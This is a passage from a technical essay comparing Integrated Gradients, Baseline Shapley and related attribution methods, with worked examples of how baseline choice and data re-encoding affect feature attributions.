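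$$\left(\int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\, d\alpha,\ \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha\right) = \left(\tfrac23,\ \tfrac13\right).$$

The box, the prediction and the comparison are the same as before, but the base now gets two thirds of the credit instead of half. The baseline can't be the cause this time, since it represents the same empty box in both encodings.

The attributions change because the path between the baseline and the input changes. Along a straight line in $u$ and $x_2$, the side and the height grow at the same rate, so the area grows as $\alpha^2$ while the height grows as $\alpha$. In the original encoding this path is the curve $(\alpha^2, \alpha)$, and the path method for that curve also gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. By the chain rule, any path method would keep its attributions if it re-encoded the whole path. But IG re-encodes only the endpoints and uses a new straight line between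 them.

A person can give the base almost any share of the credit by choosing the encoding. If $x_1 = u^k$ with $k > 0$, the attributions are $\tfrac{k}{k+1}$ and $\tfrac{1}{k+1}$, so $k = 9$ gives the base 90% and $k = \tfrac19$ gives it 10%. In practice, the adjusted model needs an extra first step to undo the re-encoding, because changing the first layer's weights and biases can undo only scalings and shifts.

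This effect requires interactions between features. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its function's values at the input and the baseline, and re-encoding the feature nonlinearly doesn't change those values.

### Ordinality

Economists studied the same problem in the 1990s. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed an axiom called ordinality, which requires cost shares to stay the same under essentially all increasing transformations of the measuring scales. Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, use an example of his with two locations at distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ from a destination. The cost of travelling from both is

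$$C(t_1, t_2) = t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}.$$

At $(1,1)$ the cost is 3, and the Aumann–Shapley method divides it into $\tfrac53$ and $\tfrac43$. If the planner measures the journeys by time instead of distance, the cost function becomes $t_1 + t_2 + t_1 t_2$, and the same method gives $\tfrac32$ to each.

Of the five well-known rules Koster lists, only the Shapley–Shubik, Moulin–Shenker and ordinally proportional rules are ordinal. The last two are not additive, and additivity corresponds to the part of linearity that concerns adding models. The Moulin–Shenker rule, for instance, also follows a path from zero to the final demands, but its path depends on the cost function.

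Wang and Zhu report that no additive method with the dummy property can satisfy both ordinality and average cost pricing. The polynomial calculation above shows why. Additivity, the dummy property and average cost pricing, together with a change of units, already force attributions of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for $x_1 x_2$ and $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ for $u^2 x_2$, but ordinality would require the two pairs to be equal.

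Their solution is to keep average cost pricing and drop additivity. The ordinally proportional rule re-encodes every demand so that the slopes all equal 1 along the straight line from zero through the final demands, then divides the cost in proportion to the re-encoded demands. This requires positive slopes. Wang and Zhu show that the rule fails for the cost function $t_1 + t_2$ if there is a third person, whose slope is 0 and can't become 1 under any re-encoding. A neural network with ReLUs often has zero slopes and can have negative ones, so this rule is not a ready replacement for IG.

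### Baseline Shapley

BShap keeps linearity and still passes every re-encoding that treats the features separately. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ have their input values and all others have their baseline values. Then

$$\mathrm{BShap}_i(x, x', f) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two features, the first gets

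$$\tfrac12\big(f(x_1, x_2') - f(x_1', x_2')\big) + \tfrac12\big(f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1', x_2)\big).$$

The formula evaluates the model only at mixtures of the input and the baseline. If the user re-encodes both, each mixture becomes the corresponding mixture in the new encoding, and the adjusted model returns the same output for it. Every $v(S)$ therefore stays the same, and so do the attributions. The re-encoding doesn't have to be linear, increasing or continuous, as long as different values of a feature remain different. But it must keep the features separate. If someone replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their sum and difference, the new attributions are for different quantities and can't be compared with the old ones feature by feature, whether the method is IG or BShap.

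| Model at $(1,1)$, baseline $(0,0)$ | IG | BShap |
|---|---|---|
| Volume from area and height, $x_1 x_2$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |
| Volume from side and height, $u^2 x_2$ | $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |
| Travel cost from distances | $(\tfrac53, \tfrac43)$ | $(\tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ |
| Travel cost from times | $(\tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ | $(\tfrac32, \tfrac32)$ |

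The two methods agree in the first and last rows. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the methods agree on every additive model with differentiable components, and on products in which each feature appears once. The methods differ on $x_1 x_2^2$, which has the same form as the volume model with the side as a feature. So for models with interactions, whether the methods agree depends on the encoding.

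The most obvious drawback of BShap is the amount of computation it requires. The exact formula uses the model's output for all $2^n$ mixtures. That means 1,024 evaluations for ten features, which is manageable, but more than $10^{235}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Sampling some of the orders makes the calculation feasible but adds random error. IG usually needs no more than a few hundred gradients, regardless of the number of features.

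The earlier objection to half-switched images still applies. With a black baseline, BShap evaluates the network on photographs with some pixels blacked out, whereas IG uses darker versions of the whole photograph. Any odd responses to the blacked-out images become part of BShap's attributions.

BShap also violates proportionality. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 216. IG splits it in proportion to the features, 180 and 36, but BShap gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find IG's answer a bit more principled, and it probably is when the features are dollars invested by two people.

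Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make a similar case for IG with a more extreme example, $(x_1 - x_1')^{100}(x_2 - x_2')$, where both features are 2 above their baselines. BShap divides the output equally, which they call naive. IG gives the first feature 100 times as much as the second, which they find equitable because the first feature enters the product 100 times. But that count depends on the encoding. If the dataset had stored $w = (x_1 - x_1')^{100}$ as the feature, $w$ would enter the product once, and IG would also divide the output equally. Their argument therefore works only if there is a reason to treat the original scale as the right one. Dollars and pieces of equipment have such a scale, but for many features the choice between a quantity and its square or logarithm is a matter of convenience.

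It is less clear how much the two methods differ on trained networks. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated observations from each of two known functions, one additive and one with interactions, and compared the attributions at 100 inputs. They judged the differences "not excessively big". Both functions had at most eight features, so this is weak evidence about images. Feng and colleagues recommend BShap for tabular data mainly because it also works for models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and have no useful gradient.

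## Which ways of choosing a baseline follow a re-encoding

IG and BShap attributions stay the same if the user re-encodes the baseline together with the input. But few users do this by hand. They choose a rule, such as "all zeros" or "the average training image", and software applies it to the data as encoded. Only some of these rules produce the re-encoded baseline when the data is re-encoded.

### A test for baseline rules

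A rule may use the input $x$, the dataset $D$ and the model $f$, so write $B(x, D, f)$ for the baseline it returns. Suppose somebody adds $m$ to every input, including those in the dataset, and adjusts the model to $f_m$. The rule follows the shift if

$$B(x + m,\ D + m,\ f_m) = B(x, D, f) + m.$$

Affine scale invariance then guarantees that IG gives the same attributions before and after the re-encoding. If the new baseline is off by $e_i$ in feature $i$, that feature's attribution in a linear model changes by $-w_i e_i$, so any error changes the attribution unless the weight $w_i$ is zero.

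| Baseline rule | What it uses | Uniform shift | Shift that varies by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | nothing | fails | fails |
| Uniform image at the dataset's minimum | dataset | follows | fails |
| Mean or minimum of each feature | dataset | follows | follows |
| Average over training examples | dataset | follows | follows |
| Blurred input | input | follows | fails, unless the shift is very smooth |
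| Maximum entropy, uniform images only | model | follows | fails |
| Maximum entropy, any image | model | follows | follows |
| PatternAttribution root | input, dataset and weights | follows | follows |

The zero vector is the same for every $m$, so it doesn't follow any shift. The black image that Kindermans and colleagues used takes its brightness from the lowest pixel value in the dataset, so it follows a uniform shift. It can't follow a checkerboard shift, because all its pixels have the same brightness.

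The rule fails in a two-pixel example. Suppose both pixels range from 0 to 1, and we add 1 to the first pixel of every input. Black becomes $(1,0)$, white becomes $(2,1)$, and the adjusted model is $2z_1 + 3z_2 - 2$. The lowest value in the dataset is still 0 because the second pixel hasn't changed, so the rule returns $(0,0)$. IG then gives the white pair $(4,3)$ instead of $(2,3)$, so the first pixel's attribution rises by 2 even though every input shifted by the same amount.

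A rule that takes the minimum separately for each pixel returns $(1,0)$ here, and IG gives $(2,3)$ again. In the original encoding, the two rules return the same black image if every pixel is black in at least one training image. So whether a baseline follows a shift depends on how the user defined it, and can't be determined from the baseline alone.

The mean of each feature follows every shift too, since the mean of $x_i + m_i$ is the old mean plus $m_i$. It doesn't follow a nonlinear re-encoding. For example, the mean of a feature's logarithms is not the logarithm of its mean. The minimum follows any increasing re-encoding, so BShap with each feature's minimum as the baseline gives the same attributions in every encoding that preserves the order of each feature's values.

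### Averages over training examples

Instead of picking one baseline, some methods average over many. Expected gradients, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* credits to Erion and colleagues, is the average of IG with baselines drawn from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', f)\big].$$

Random-baseline Shapley, one of the variants that Sundararajan and Najmi compare, averages BShap attributions over baselines drawn from the training data. A shift moves every training example by $m$, so neither the individual attributions nor their average changes.

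Averaging IG over baselines is different from using IG with the average baseline. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ and a dataset in which half the examples are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. At the input $(1,1)$, IG gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,0)$ with the baseline $(1,1)$, so expected gradients gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. IG with the mean $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ as its baseline gives $(\tfrac38, \tfrac38)$. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function and dataset to warn against drawing each feature independently, which also produces the baselines $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. This lowers the average output over the baselines from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac14$, which raises the total attribution from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$. All of these procedures follow every shift, but they do not all give the same attributions.

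### Blurred images and random noise

A blurred copy of the input is an attractive baseline for photographs because it removes detail without introducing a new colour. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If $K$ is this operation, blurring $x + m$ gives $Kx + Km$, so the rule follows a shift by $m$ exactly when $Km = m$.

Blurring leaves a uniform image unchanged, except near the borders if the software pads the image with zeros. A fine checkerboard blurs into grey, so almost the whole pattern remains in the difference between input and baseline, and IG assigns credit to it. Blurring barely changes a brightness that varies gradually across the image, so the rule nearly follows that shift, even though it differs from pixel to pixel.

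*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also considers random noise and a "maximum distance" image, which replaces each pixel with the permitted value farthest from its actual one. If every pixel shifts by the same amount, uniform noise and the maximum distance image follow the shift as long as the permitted range moves with the data. For a checkerboard shift, each pixel would need its own range. Gaussian noise centred on the input follows every shift if nothing clips it to a range, but a change of units also requires rescaling the noise level.

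### The input that leaves a classifier least certain

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that most baselines look uninformative to people and may still be informative to the model. To a classifier that separates black images from white ones, for example, a black image is clear evidence. Tan proposes using the input on which the classifier is least certain. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability it gives to class $c$, the baseline maximises the entropy

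$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c(x) \log p_c(x),$$

which is largest when all classes are equally likely. The user finds this input by gradient ascent.

The adjusted model gives $z$ the probabilities that the original gave $z - m$. If an input maximised the entropy before the shift, that input plus $m$ maximises it afterwards, so the baseline follows every shift. This assumes a single maximum. If there are several, a search that starts from zero in both encodings may end at different ones. Tan also has a version that needs less computation because it searches only uniform images. It follows uniform shifts but not the checkerboard shift, for the same reason as the black image.

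Tan repeated the shift experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5 and a cross-shaped shift, moving the zero baseline along with the data. The heatmap stayed the same under the uniform shift. Tan reports that it changed under the cross-shaped shift, and concludes that no IG baseline makes attributions invariant to shifts of this kind. This contradicts the proof of affine scale invariance, which allows a different shift for each feature.

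Tan's explanation relies on a plot of the model's entropy at images of uniform brightness. After a cross-shaped shift, the counterpart of such an image contains a cross, so it isn't on the plot. The distorted curve is therefore no evidence that the original path has disappeared. IG cannot change if the biases cancel the shift exactly and the baseline moves by the same amount, so one of these conditions probably did not hold in the experiment. One possible cause is a convolutional network, whose shared biases can't cancel a cross.

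The evidence that this baseline gives better heatmaps is mixed. Tan replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much the classifier's uncertainty rose. On a fully connected digit network, the unrestricted baseline had the best mean score, 0.321 against 0.272 for the zero baseline. On a convolutional network, it scored 0.511 and the zero baseline scored 0.531. The replacement pixels came from the maximum-entropy image, which presumably gave that baseline an advantage.

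### Why PatternAttribution passed

PatternAttribution, the one attribution method that passed all three shift tests, gives each neuron the root point

$$x_0 = x - a\,(w \cdot x), \qquad \text{with } a \cdot w = 1,$$

where $w$ holds the neuron's weights. For a linear neuron with output $y$, the vector $a$ comes from the data:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w \cdot \mathrm{cov}[x, y]}.$$

Its entries measure how strongly each input varies together with the output. Putting this root into the rule that deep Taylor decomposition uses to pass an amount $s$ down to the neuron's inputs leaves

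$$w \odot a\, s.$$

A shift changes neither the covariances nor $y$, so $a$, $w$ and the attribution stay the same. A change of units also leaves the attribution unchanged, because it multiplies a covariance by $c_i$ and divides the corresponding weight by $c_i$.

The root $x_0$ moves by exactly $m$ only if its formula uses the neuron's full output, $w \cdot x + b$. Kindermans and colleagues print the formula with $w \cdot x$ alone, which makes the root move by $m - a\,(w \cdot m)$. The choice of formula doesn't affect the attributions, because $w \cdot x$ cancels out of them.

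For the two-pixel model $2x_1 + 3x_2$, suppose the pixels vary independently with equal variance. Then $a = (\tfrac{2}{13}, \tfrac{3}{13})$, and the pixels get $\tfrac{4}{13}$ and $\tfrac{9}{13}$ of the output, or about $(1.54, 3.46)$ for the white pair. With the bias included, the root is about $(0.23, -0.15)$, where the output is 0. Subtracting 1 from both pixels moves the root to about $(-0.77, -1.15)$, where the output is still 0, and leaves the attributions unchanged. For this model, PatternAttribution is IG with the root as its baseline.

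Neurons followed by a ReLU need a different formula, in which $E_+$ averages only over inputs that make $y$ positive. Kindermans and colleagues give

$$a = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w \cdot \big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)}.$$

They say that it compensates for the shift because it depends on covariance, but the printed formula doesn't quite do this. Adding $m$ to the data changes the numerator by $m\,(E_+[y] - E[y])$, which is usually not zero. Replacing $E[y]$ with $E_+[y]$ removes this extra term, because the numerator then becomes the covariance among the inputs that switch the neuron on. Their heatmaps did not change, so their code may have used that version or reused the first network's patterns for the second.

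### Normalising the data first

Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalising the data as a partial remedy. If the user first subtracts each feature's mean $\mu$, the original encoding gives $x - \mu$, and an encoding shifted by $m$ gives $(x + m) - (\mu + m)$, which is also $x - \mu$. A zero baseline then represents the same input in every shifted copy of the dataset.

It no longer means what it did, though. Zero in the normalised encoding is $\mu$ in the original one, so

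$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x - \mu,\ 0,\ \tilde f) = \mathrm{IG}_i(x, \mu, f), \qquad \text{where } \tilde f(u) = f(u + \mu).$$

Normalising the inputs and keeping a zero baseline is equivalent to using the mean as the baseline without normalising. For a dataset with equal numbers of black and white pixel pairs, the mean is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the white pair's attributions are $(1, 1.5)$ in every shifted encoding. However, these attributions are relative to mid-grey, so anyone who wants a comparison with black still has to specify black as the baseline.

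The shifts that normalisation cancels depend on how it is done. Subtracting a single mean from all the pixels cancels only uniform shifts. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation also cancels changes of units, so even the plain gradient becomes comparable across units. Neither step cancels logarithms or other nonlinear re-encodings.

### The price of using data

A baseline computed from data makes the attribution depend on the dataset as well as the function. If most of the pairs in a dataset are black and the mean is $(0.1, 0.1)$, the same white pair gets $(1.8, 2.7)$ from the same model, instead of the $(1, 1.5)$ it got with the evenly mixed dataset. PatternAttribution also depends on the dataset. If the two pixels are equal in every training image, $a$ becomes $(\tfrac15, \tfrac15)$ and the attributions become $(2,3)$, whereas independent pixels gave $(1.54, 3.46)$. An organisation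 that updates its reference data will change its explanations even if the model stays the same, and an outside auditor can't reproduce them without the data.

Two identical functions with different training data can therefore get different attributions. Whether this violates implementation invariance depends on what counts as the method.

If the baseline is an argument, as in $A(x, x', f)$, IG gives identical functions identical attributions for the same input and baseline. Two users with different datasets have supplied different baselines, so their attributions can differ without violating this requirement. Sundararajan and Najmi define their methods this way, and for random-baseline Shapley they make the whole distribution an argument.

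If the rule for choosing the baseline is part of the method, the method should need only $x$ and $f$, but a data-based rule also needs a dataset. Implementation invariance then fails whenever the rule uses each network's own training data. It holds if the rule uses the same reference dataset for every network. The zero vector also satisfies implementation invariance under this reading, as does the maximum-entropy baseline when its maximum is unique, because that baseline depends only on the outputs for all the classes.

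Even with a fixed dataset, PatternAttribution can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. One network can compute $2x_1 + 3x_2$ in a single step, while another computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$ first and then adds them. With independent pixels, the first network gives the white pair about $(1.54, 3.46)$ and the second gives it about $(1.58, 3.42)$, because each of the second network's two hidden neurons has its own root.

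The rule for choosing a baseline can be treated as part of the method, or the baseline can be treated as an argument to it. Either reading is reasonable, but the same one should apply to both input invariance and implementation invariance. The shift test treats the rule as part of the method, which is why IG with a zero baseline fails it. On that reading, using a per-feature mean as the baseline gains input invariance but loses implementation invariance, unless all networks share a dataset. If the baseline is an argument, neither failure counts against IG. Mixing the two readings makes data-based baselines appear to gain input invariance without losing implementation invariance.

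### Should the zero point matter?

One reason to require a baseline to follow a shift is that the encoding is arbitrary. Whoever prepared the data chose it, often for numerical convenience, and it has no bearing on why the model made a prediction. The requirement also prevents one way to cheat. Suppose a loan model lowers the scores of a group's members through a feature that is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. With a zero baseline, the feature gets a negative attribution for members. If the lender swaps the two codes and adjusts the model to match, every decision stays the same, but the feature's attribution becomes exactly 0 for every member. With the feature's mean as the baseline, the attribution would be the same in both codings.

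However, zero sometimes has a real meaning. In a table of word counts, it means that the word doesn't occur. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from recordings of brain activity, uses a zero baseline to represent the complete absence of a signal. Alternatives such as the mean can be worse. The mean follows every shift, but it can describe an impossible input. If a word occurs once in 3% of documents, its mean count is 0.03, which no document can have.

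This is a good reason to choose the empty document as the baseline, but it doesn't justify keeping the number 0 after a re-encoding. If somebody adds 1 to every count, the empty document becomes a row of ones, and a user who wants to compare with an empty document should use that row as the baseline. In practice, a person knows what zero represents, but an attribution library has only the numbers, so it can't adjust its default baseline to match the new encoding.

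People can also be wrong about which value means absence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes an altered set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the label, at $255\,y/9$ for the digit $y$. A black corner therefore marks the digit 0, although it looks like empty background. A network trained on this dataset scores above 99% and relies heavily on the corner. Expected gradients reveals this reliance, but IG with a black baseline gives the corner an attribution of zero in every picture of a 0, because the corner has the same value as the baseline.

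Another objection is that no single baseline is the right one to preserve, because the right baseline depends on the question being asked. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a loan applicant who was refused and wants to know what to change. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that only the features the applicant can change receive attribution. They concede that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort, and suggest random baselines where no single one is compelling.

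None of this conflicts with the input invariance test, because a user can re-encode whichever baseline they choose. However, passing the test doesn't show that the baseline was well chosen. The freedom to choose a baseline that makes an explanation useful to an applicant would also let a lender hide a feature, by choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on that feature. This baseline would still pass the test, because it would shift with the inputs. Input invariance keeps the choice of baseline from depending on the encoding, but someone still has to choose the baseline and justify it.

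### Recommendations from 2025 and 2026

In 2020, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs and did not pick a best one. Training images and uniform noise did better than most in a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels, but all the baselines were about equal, and barely better than random, in a test that removed a box around the centre of the heatmap. Recent papers are more likely to recommend a baseline, usually for a particular kind of data.

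Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) make the most general proposal in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. They argue that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. It should also lie within the data distribution and be the closest such point to the input, so that the straight path between them doesn't cross the boundary again. Their algorithm moves a starting point back and forth between examples of the two classes until the probabilities are equal.

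This baseline follows every shift, because adding the same constant to all inputs leaves the distances between them unchanged, but it may not follow a change of units. Take a classifier whose probability depends on $2x_1 + 3x_2$. The shortest route to its boundary changes each pixel in proportion to that pixel's weight, so IG splits the credit in proportion to the squared weights, 4 to 9, and the first pixel gets 31%. Re-encoding the first pixel in numbers ten times as large reduces its weight to 0.2 and its share to 0.4%. The proposal therefore needs a convention about units, such as dividing each pixel by its standard deviation.

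Morasso and colleagues count it as an advantage that their baseline gives only positive attributions. In the linear case this is automatic, since squares are never negative. But when every attribution is positive, the signs don't show whether a high or a low value favoured the prediction. To recover that information, they recommend inspecting the average gradient and the distance from the baseline separately. They tested only on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features mattered.

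Work on medical images suggests using real examples as the baseline instead. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers of tissue slides that take numerical representations of image patches as input, where a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning. It also rejects the dataset mean, which tends to favour the more common class. For a slide with a tumour, it draws the baseline from slides without one. Any shift applied to the data also applies to these slides, so the baseline shifts with it. This choice also makes explicit that the attribution should explain why this slide is positive when others are not.

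*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise sees an advantage in an explicit baseline because it "states the question being asked". It finds the idea of a null state ambiguous for weather and other changing systems, and lists a seasonal average, a reference forecast and another run of the same forecast as candidates. It warns that an average state may never occur, as is common with many variables, and that a model may behave badly there. This problem is separate from re-encoding, since the mean does follow shifts.

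*FRInGe* (2026) reports a growing view that some baselines are more appropriate than others and that researchers should select or weight them accordingly. It specifies the reference as a distribution over the model's predictions. This distribution needs no re-encoding because predictions are the same in every encoding, but the method still has to connect it to actual inputs. The study of brain recordings runs IG on 4,000 test samples with two baselines, zeros and noise that matches the mean and variance of the training data, to see how stable the explanations are.

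These papers agree that zero needs a justification but disagree about what should replace it, which makes it more important to report the baseline. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to publish every heatmap or ranking with its assumptions, including the reference. Writing only "zero baseline" is not enough. In Tan's digit experiments, the pixels ran from $-0.42$ to $2.82$, so zero was a dark grey about 13% of the way from black to white. Writing "a black image, stored as $-0.42$" lets readers make the same comparison in any encoding.

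## Changing a single input without changing the model's output

A single input can change while the model and the dataset stay the same, and sometimes the model's output stays the same too. This differs from re-encoding a dataset, where every input changes and somebody adjusts the model to match. Kindermans and colleagues required an attribution method to mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. Their wording covers both cases, but it is harder to decide what the attribution should do when only a single input changes.

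Take the model

$$h(x) = x_1 + x_2$$

and move the input from $(2,1)$ to $(3,0)$. The output is 3 both times. With a baseline of zero, completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity determine the attribution of a linear model, so every method that satisfies them gives $(2,1)$ for the first input and $(3,0)$ for the second.

A baseline computed from the dataset, such as its mean, doesn't help. Relative to any baseline $x'$, the attribution of $h$ is $(x_1 - x_1',\ x_2 - x_2')$. The dataset hasn't changed, so its mean stays fixed and the attribution changes by $(1,-1)$. If the mean is $(1,1)$, the attributions go from $(1,0)$ to $(2,-1)$.

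Every linear model with at least two features allows an input to change without changing the output. The same is true of every network with fewer first-layer neurons than input features, because some pattern $m$ contributes nothing to any of those neurons, so adding it to an input leaves the output unchanged.

### Did the attribution fail?

The vector $(1,-1)$ can be seen as a pattern that makes one pixel of an image brighter and the other darker. Adding it to any image leaves the output of $h$ unchanged, yet the pattern appears in the attribution at full strength. This was also the complaint about IG in the checkerboard test, but here no biases have been adjusted. A person who sees the attribution $(3,0)$ may conclude that the model relies only on the first pixel. The gradient avoids this problem because it is $(1,1)$ at both inputs.

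Suppose that the features are the incomes of two partners and $h$ is their household income. At $(3,0)$ one partner earns everything, so an attribution of $(2,1)$ would credit the other with money they didn't earn. The model is sensitive to both incomes, since raising the first from 2 to 3 raises the output to 4, and cutting the second from 1 to 0 brings it back to 3. IG with $(2,1)$ as the baseline and $(3,0)$ as the input gives $(1,-1)$, which correctly shows two changes that cancel, while an attribution that stayed the same would hide both.

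The two sides disagree about what counts as a feature. The model's output depends on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, but one combination of them has no effect on it. If we describe the input by its sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and its difference $d = x_1 - x_2$, the model becomes $s$, and the move changes $(s,d)$ from $(3,1)$ to $(3,3)$. IG with a zero baseline gives $(3,0)$ both times, because $d$ has no influence. So the attribution does stay the same, as the output does, if the combination that has no effect is treated as a feature.

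The defence of IG seems right for incomes, because each feature means something by itself. It is weaker for pixels, because few people care about a single pixel, and a pattern in a heatmap looks like evidence that the model uses the pattern.

### When a shift leaves the function unchanged

The move from $(2,1)$ to $(3,0)$ adds $m = (1,-1)$. Suppose that somebody adds the same $m$ to every input and adjusts the model as in the shift test. The adjusted model is

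$$h_m(z) = h(z - m) = (z_1 - 1) + (z_2 + 1) = z_1 + z_2,$$

which is $h$ again. The same shift is therefore both a re-encoding and a symmetry of the model.

A baseline rule that uses only the function cannot follow this shift. The function is the same before and after the shift, so the rule must return the same baseline $B(h)$ both times. To follow the shift, it would have to return $B(h) + m$ afterward, which is a different point.

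The maximum-entropy baseline is an example. If a classifier's probabilities depend only on $x_1 + x_2$, its entropy is the same at every input along a line where that sum is constant. The software has to pick one input from a line where entropy is highest, and the function contains no information about whether anyone has shifted the data.

The dataset does contain this information. If its mean is $(1,1)$ and every input shifts by $m$, the mean becomes $(2,0)$, and the attribution is $(1,0)$ before and after. If only one input shifts, the mean stays at $(1,1)$ and the attribution becomes $(2,-1)$. The function and the two inputs are the same in both cases, so a method can't distinguish a re-encoding from a change to one input without using the rest of the data.

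### Swaps and translations

Swapping the two features of $(2,1)$ gives $(1,2)$, and the output of $h$ is still 3. IG with a zero baseline now gives $(1,2)$ instead of $(2,1)$. Few people would want the attribution to stay at $(2,1)$, because the credit for the larger value should move with it to the second position. Similarly, if a picture of a dog moves ten pixels to the right and the classifier's score stays the same, the highlighted region should also move ten pixels to the right.

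Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which rearranges the features without changing their values. If the model has the symmetry $f(Px) = f(x)$, there are two possible requirements for the attribution:

- Invariance: $A(Px) = A(x)$.
- Equivariance: $A(Px) = P\,A(x)$.

Equivariance is the right requirement here. Requiring invariance as well would give $A(x) = P\,A(x)$, so two features that the model treats alike would have to receive equal attributions even when their values differ. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that this stronger symmetry axiom is incompatible with completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity, although they find it more natural than the 2017 version. Equivariance alone only requires that if the input $(1,3)$ gets attributions $(1,3)$, then the input $(3,1)$ gets $(3,1)$, and IG satisfies this.

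### Explanation invariance and equivariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) give a general theory of these requirements in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They consider structured data, such as images, time series and graphs, and exclude ordinary tables. The model must be invariant under a finite group $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations. A group includes the transformation that does nothing, an inverse for each transformation, and every combination of two transformations. Each transformation $g$ acts on an input as an invertible matrix $\rho[g]$, and invariance means that $f(\rho[g]x) = f(x)$ for all $g$ and $x$.

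One of their examples is a recording of a heartbeat that wraps around, so that whatever leaves at one end comes back at the other. The recording can start at any moment and still show the same heartbeat. If the recording is shifted, a heatmap over time should shift with it, but explanations that list the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or the human concepts that the network detects in the input, should not change.

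Real methods may meet the requirement only approximately, so Crabbé and van der Schaar score each explanation $e(x)$ by its average similarity to the ideal:

$$\mathrm{Inv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} s\big(e(\rho[g]x),\ e(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Equiv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} s\big(e(\rho[g]x),\ \rho'[g]\,e(x)\big).$$

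Here $\rho'[g]$ is how the explanation should transform. For an attribution, it is the same matrix that transforms the input. For vectors of real numbers, $s$ is the cosine of the angle between them, so a perfect score is 1.

For example, suppose the group contains only the swap and the identity, which leaves the input unchanged, and IG explains $h$ with the baseline $(1,0)$. At $(2,1)$ the attribution is $(1,1)$, which stays the same when its entries are swapped. At the swapped input $(1,2)$, IG gives $(0,2)$. The cosine between $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ is about 0.71, and the identity scores 1, so the equivariance score, which is the average of the two, is about 0.85.

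The cosine ignores the length of a vector. Crabbé and van der Schaar defend this by arguing that the ranking and relative importance of the features don't depend on scale. That is reasonable for a heatmap, but a method could double every attribution after a transformation, violating completeness, and still score 1. A useless method can also easily score 1. For example, dividing the output equally among all pixels gives a uniform heatmap, which is perfectly equivariant under translations.

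Their theoretical guarantees depend on what a method computes:

| Explanation | Requirement | Condition for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Equivariance | The matrices preserve lengths |
| IG, gradient times input | Equivariance | The matrices are permutations and leave the baseline unchanged |
| Ablation, which replaces one feature with its baseline value | Equivariance | Same as for IG |
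| Influential training examples, from the model's loss | Invariance | None |
| Influential training examples, from an internal layer | Invariance | The layer's output is invariant |
| Concepts, from an internal layer | Invariance | The layer's output is invariant |

### The proof for permutations

Suppose that $f(Px) = f(x)$ for every $x$ and that $Px' = x'$. Differentiating the first equation gives $P^{\top}\nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x)$. The transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse, so

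$$\nabla f(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x).$$

The straight line to the new input is the rearranged version of the old line, because the baseline doesn't move:

$$x' + \alpha(Px - x') = P\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Putting both facts into the formula for IG, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(Px) = P(x - x') \odot P\!\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha = P\,\mathrm{IG}(x).$$

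The last step holds because rearranging two lists in the same way and then multiplying them entry by entry gives the same result as multiplying first and rearranging afterwards. The proof also works if a finite sum replaces the integral, so the usual numerical approximation preserves the symmetry.

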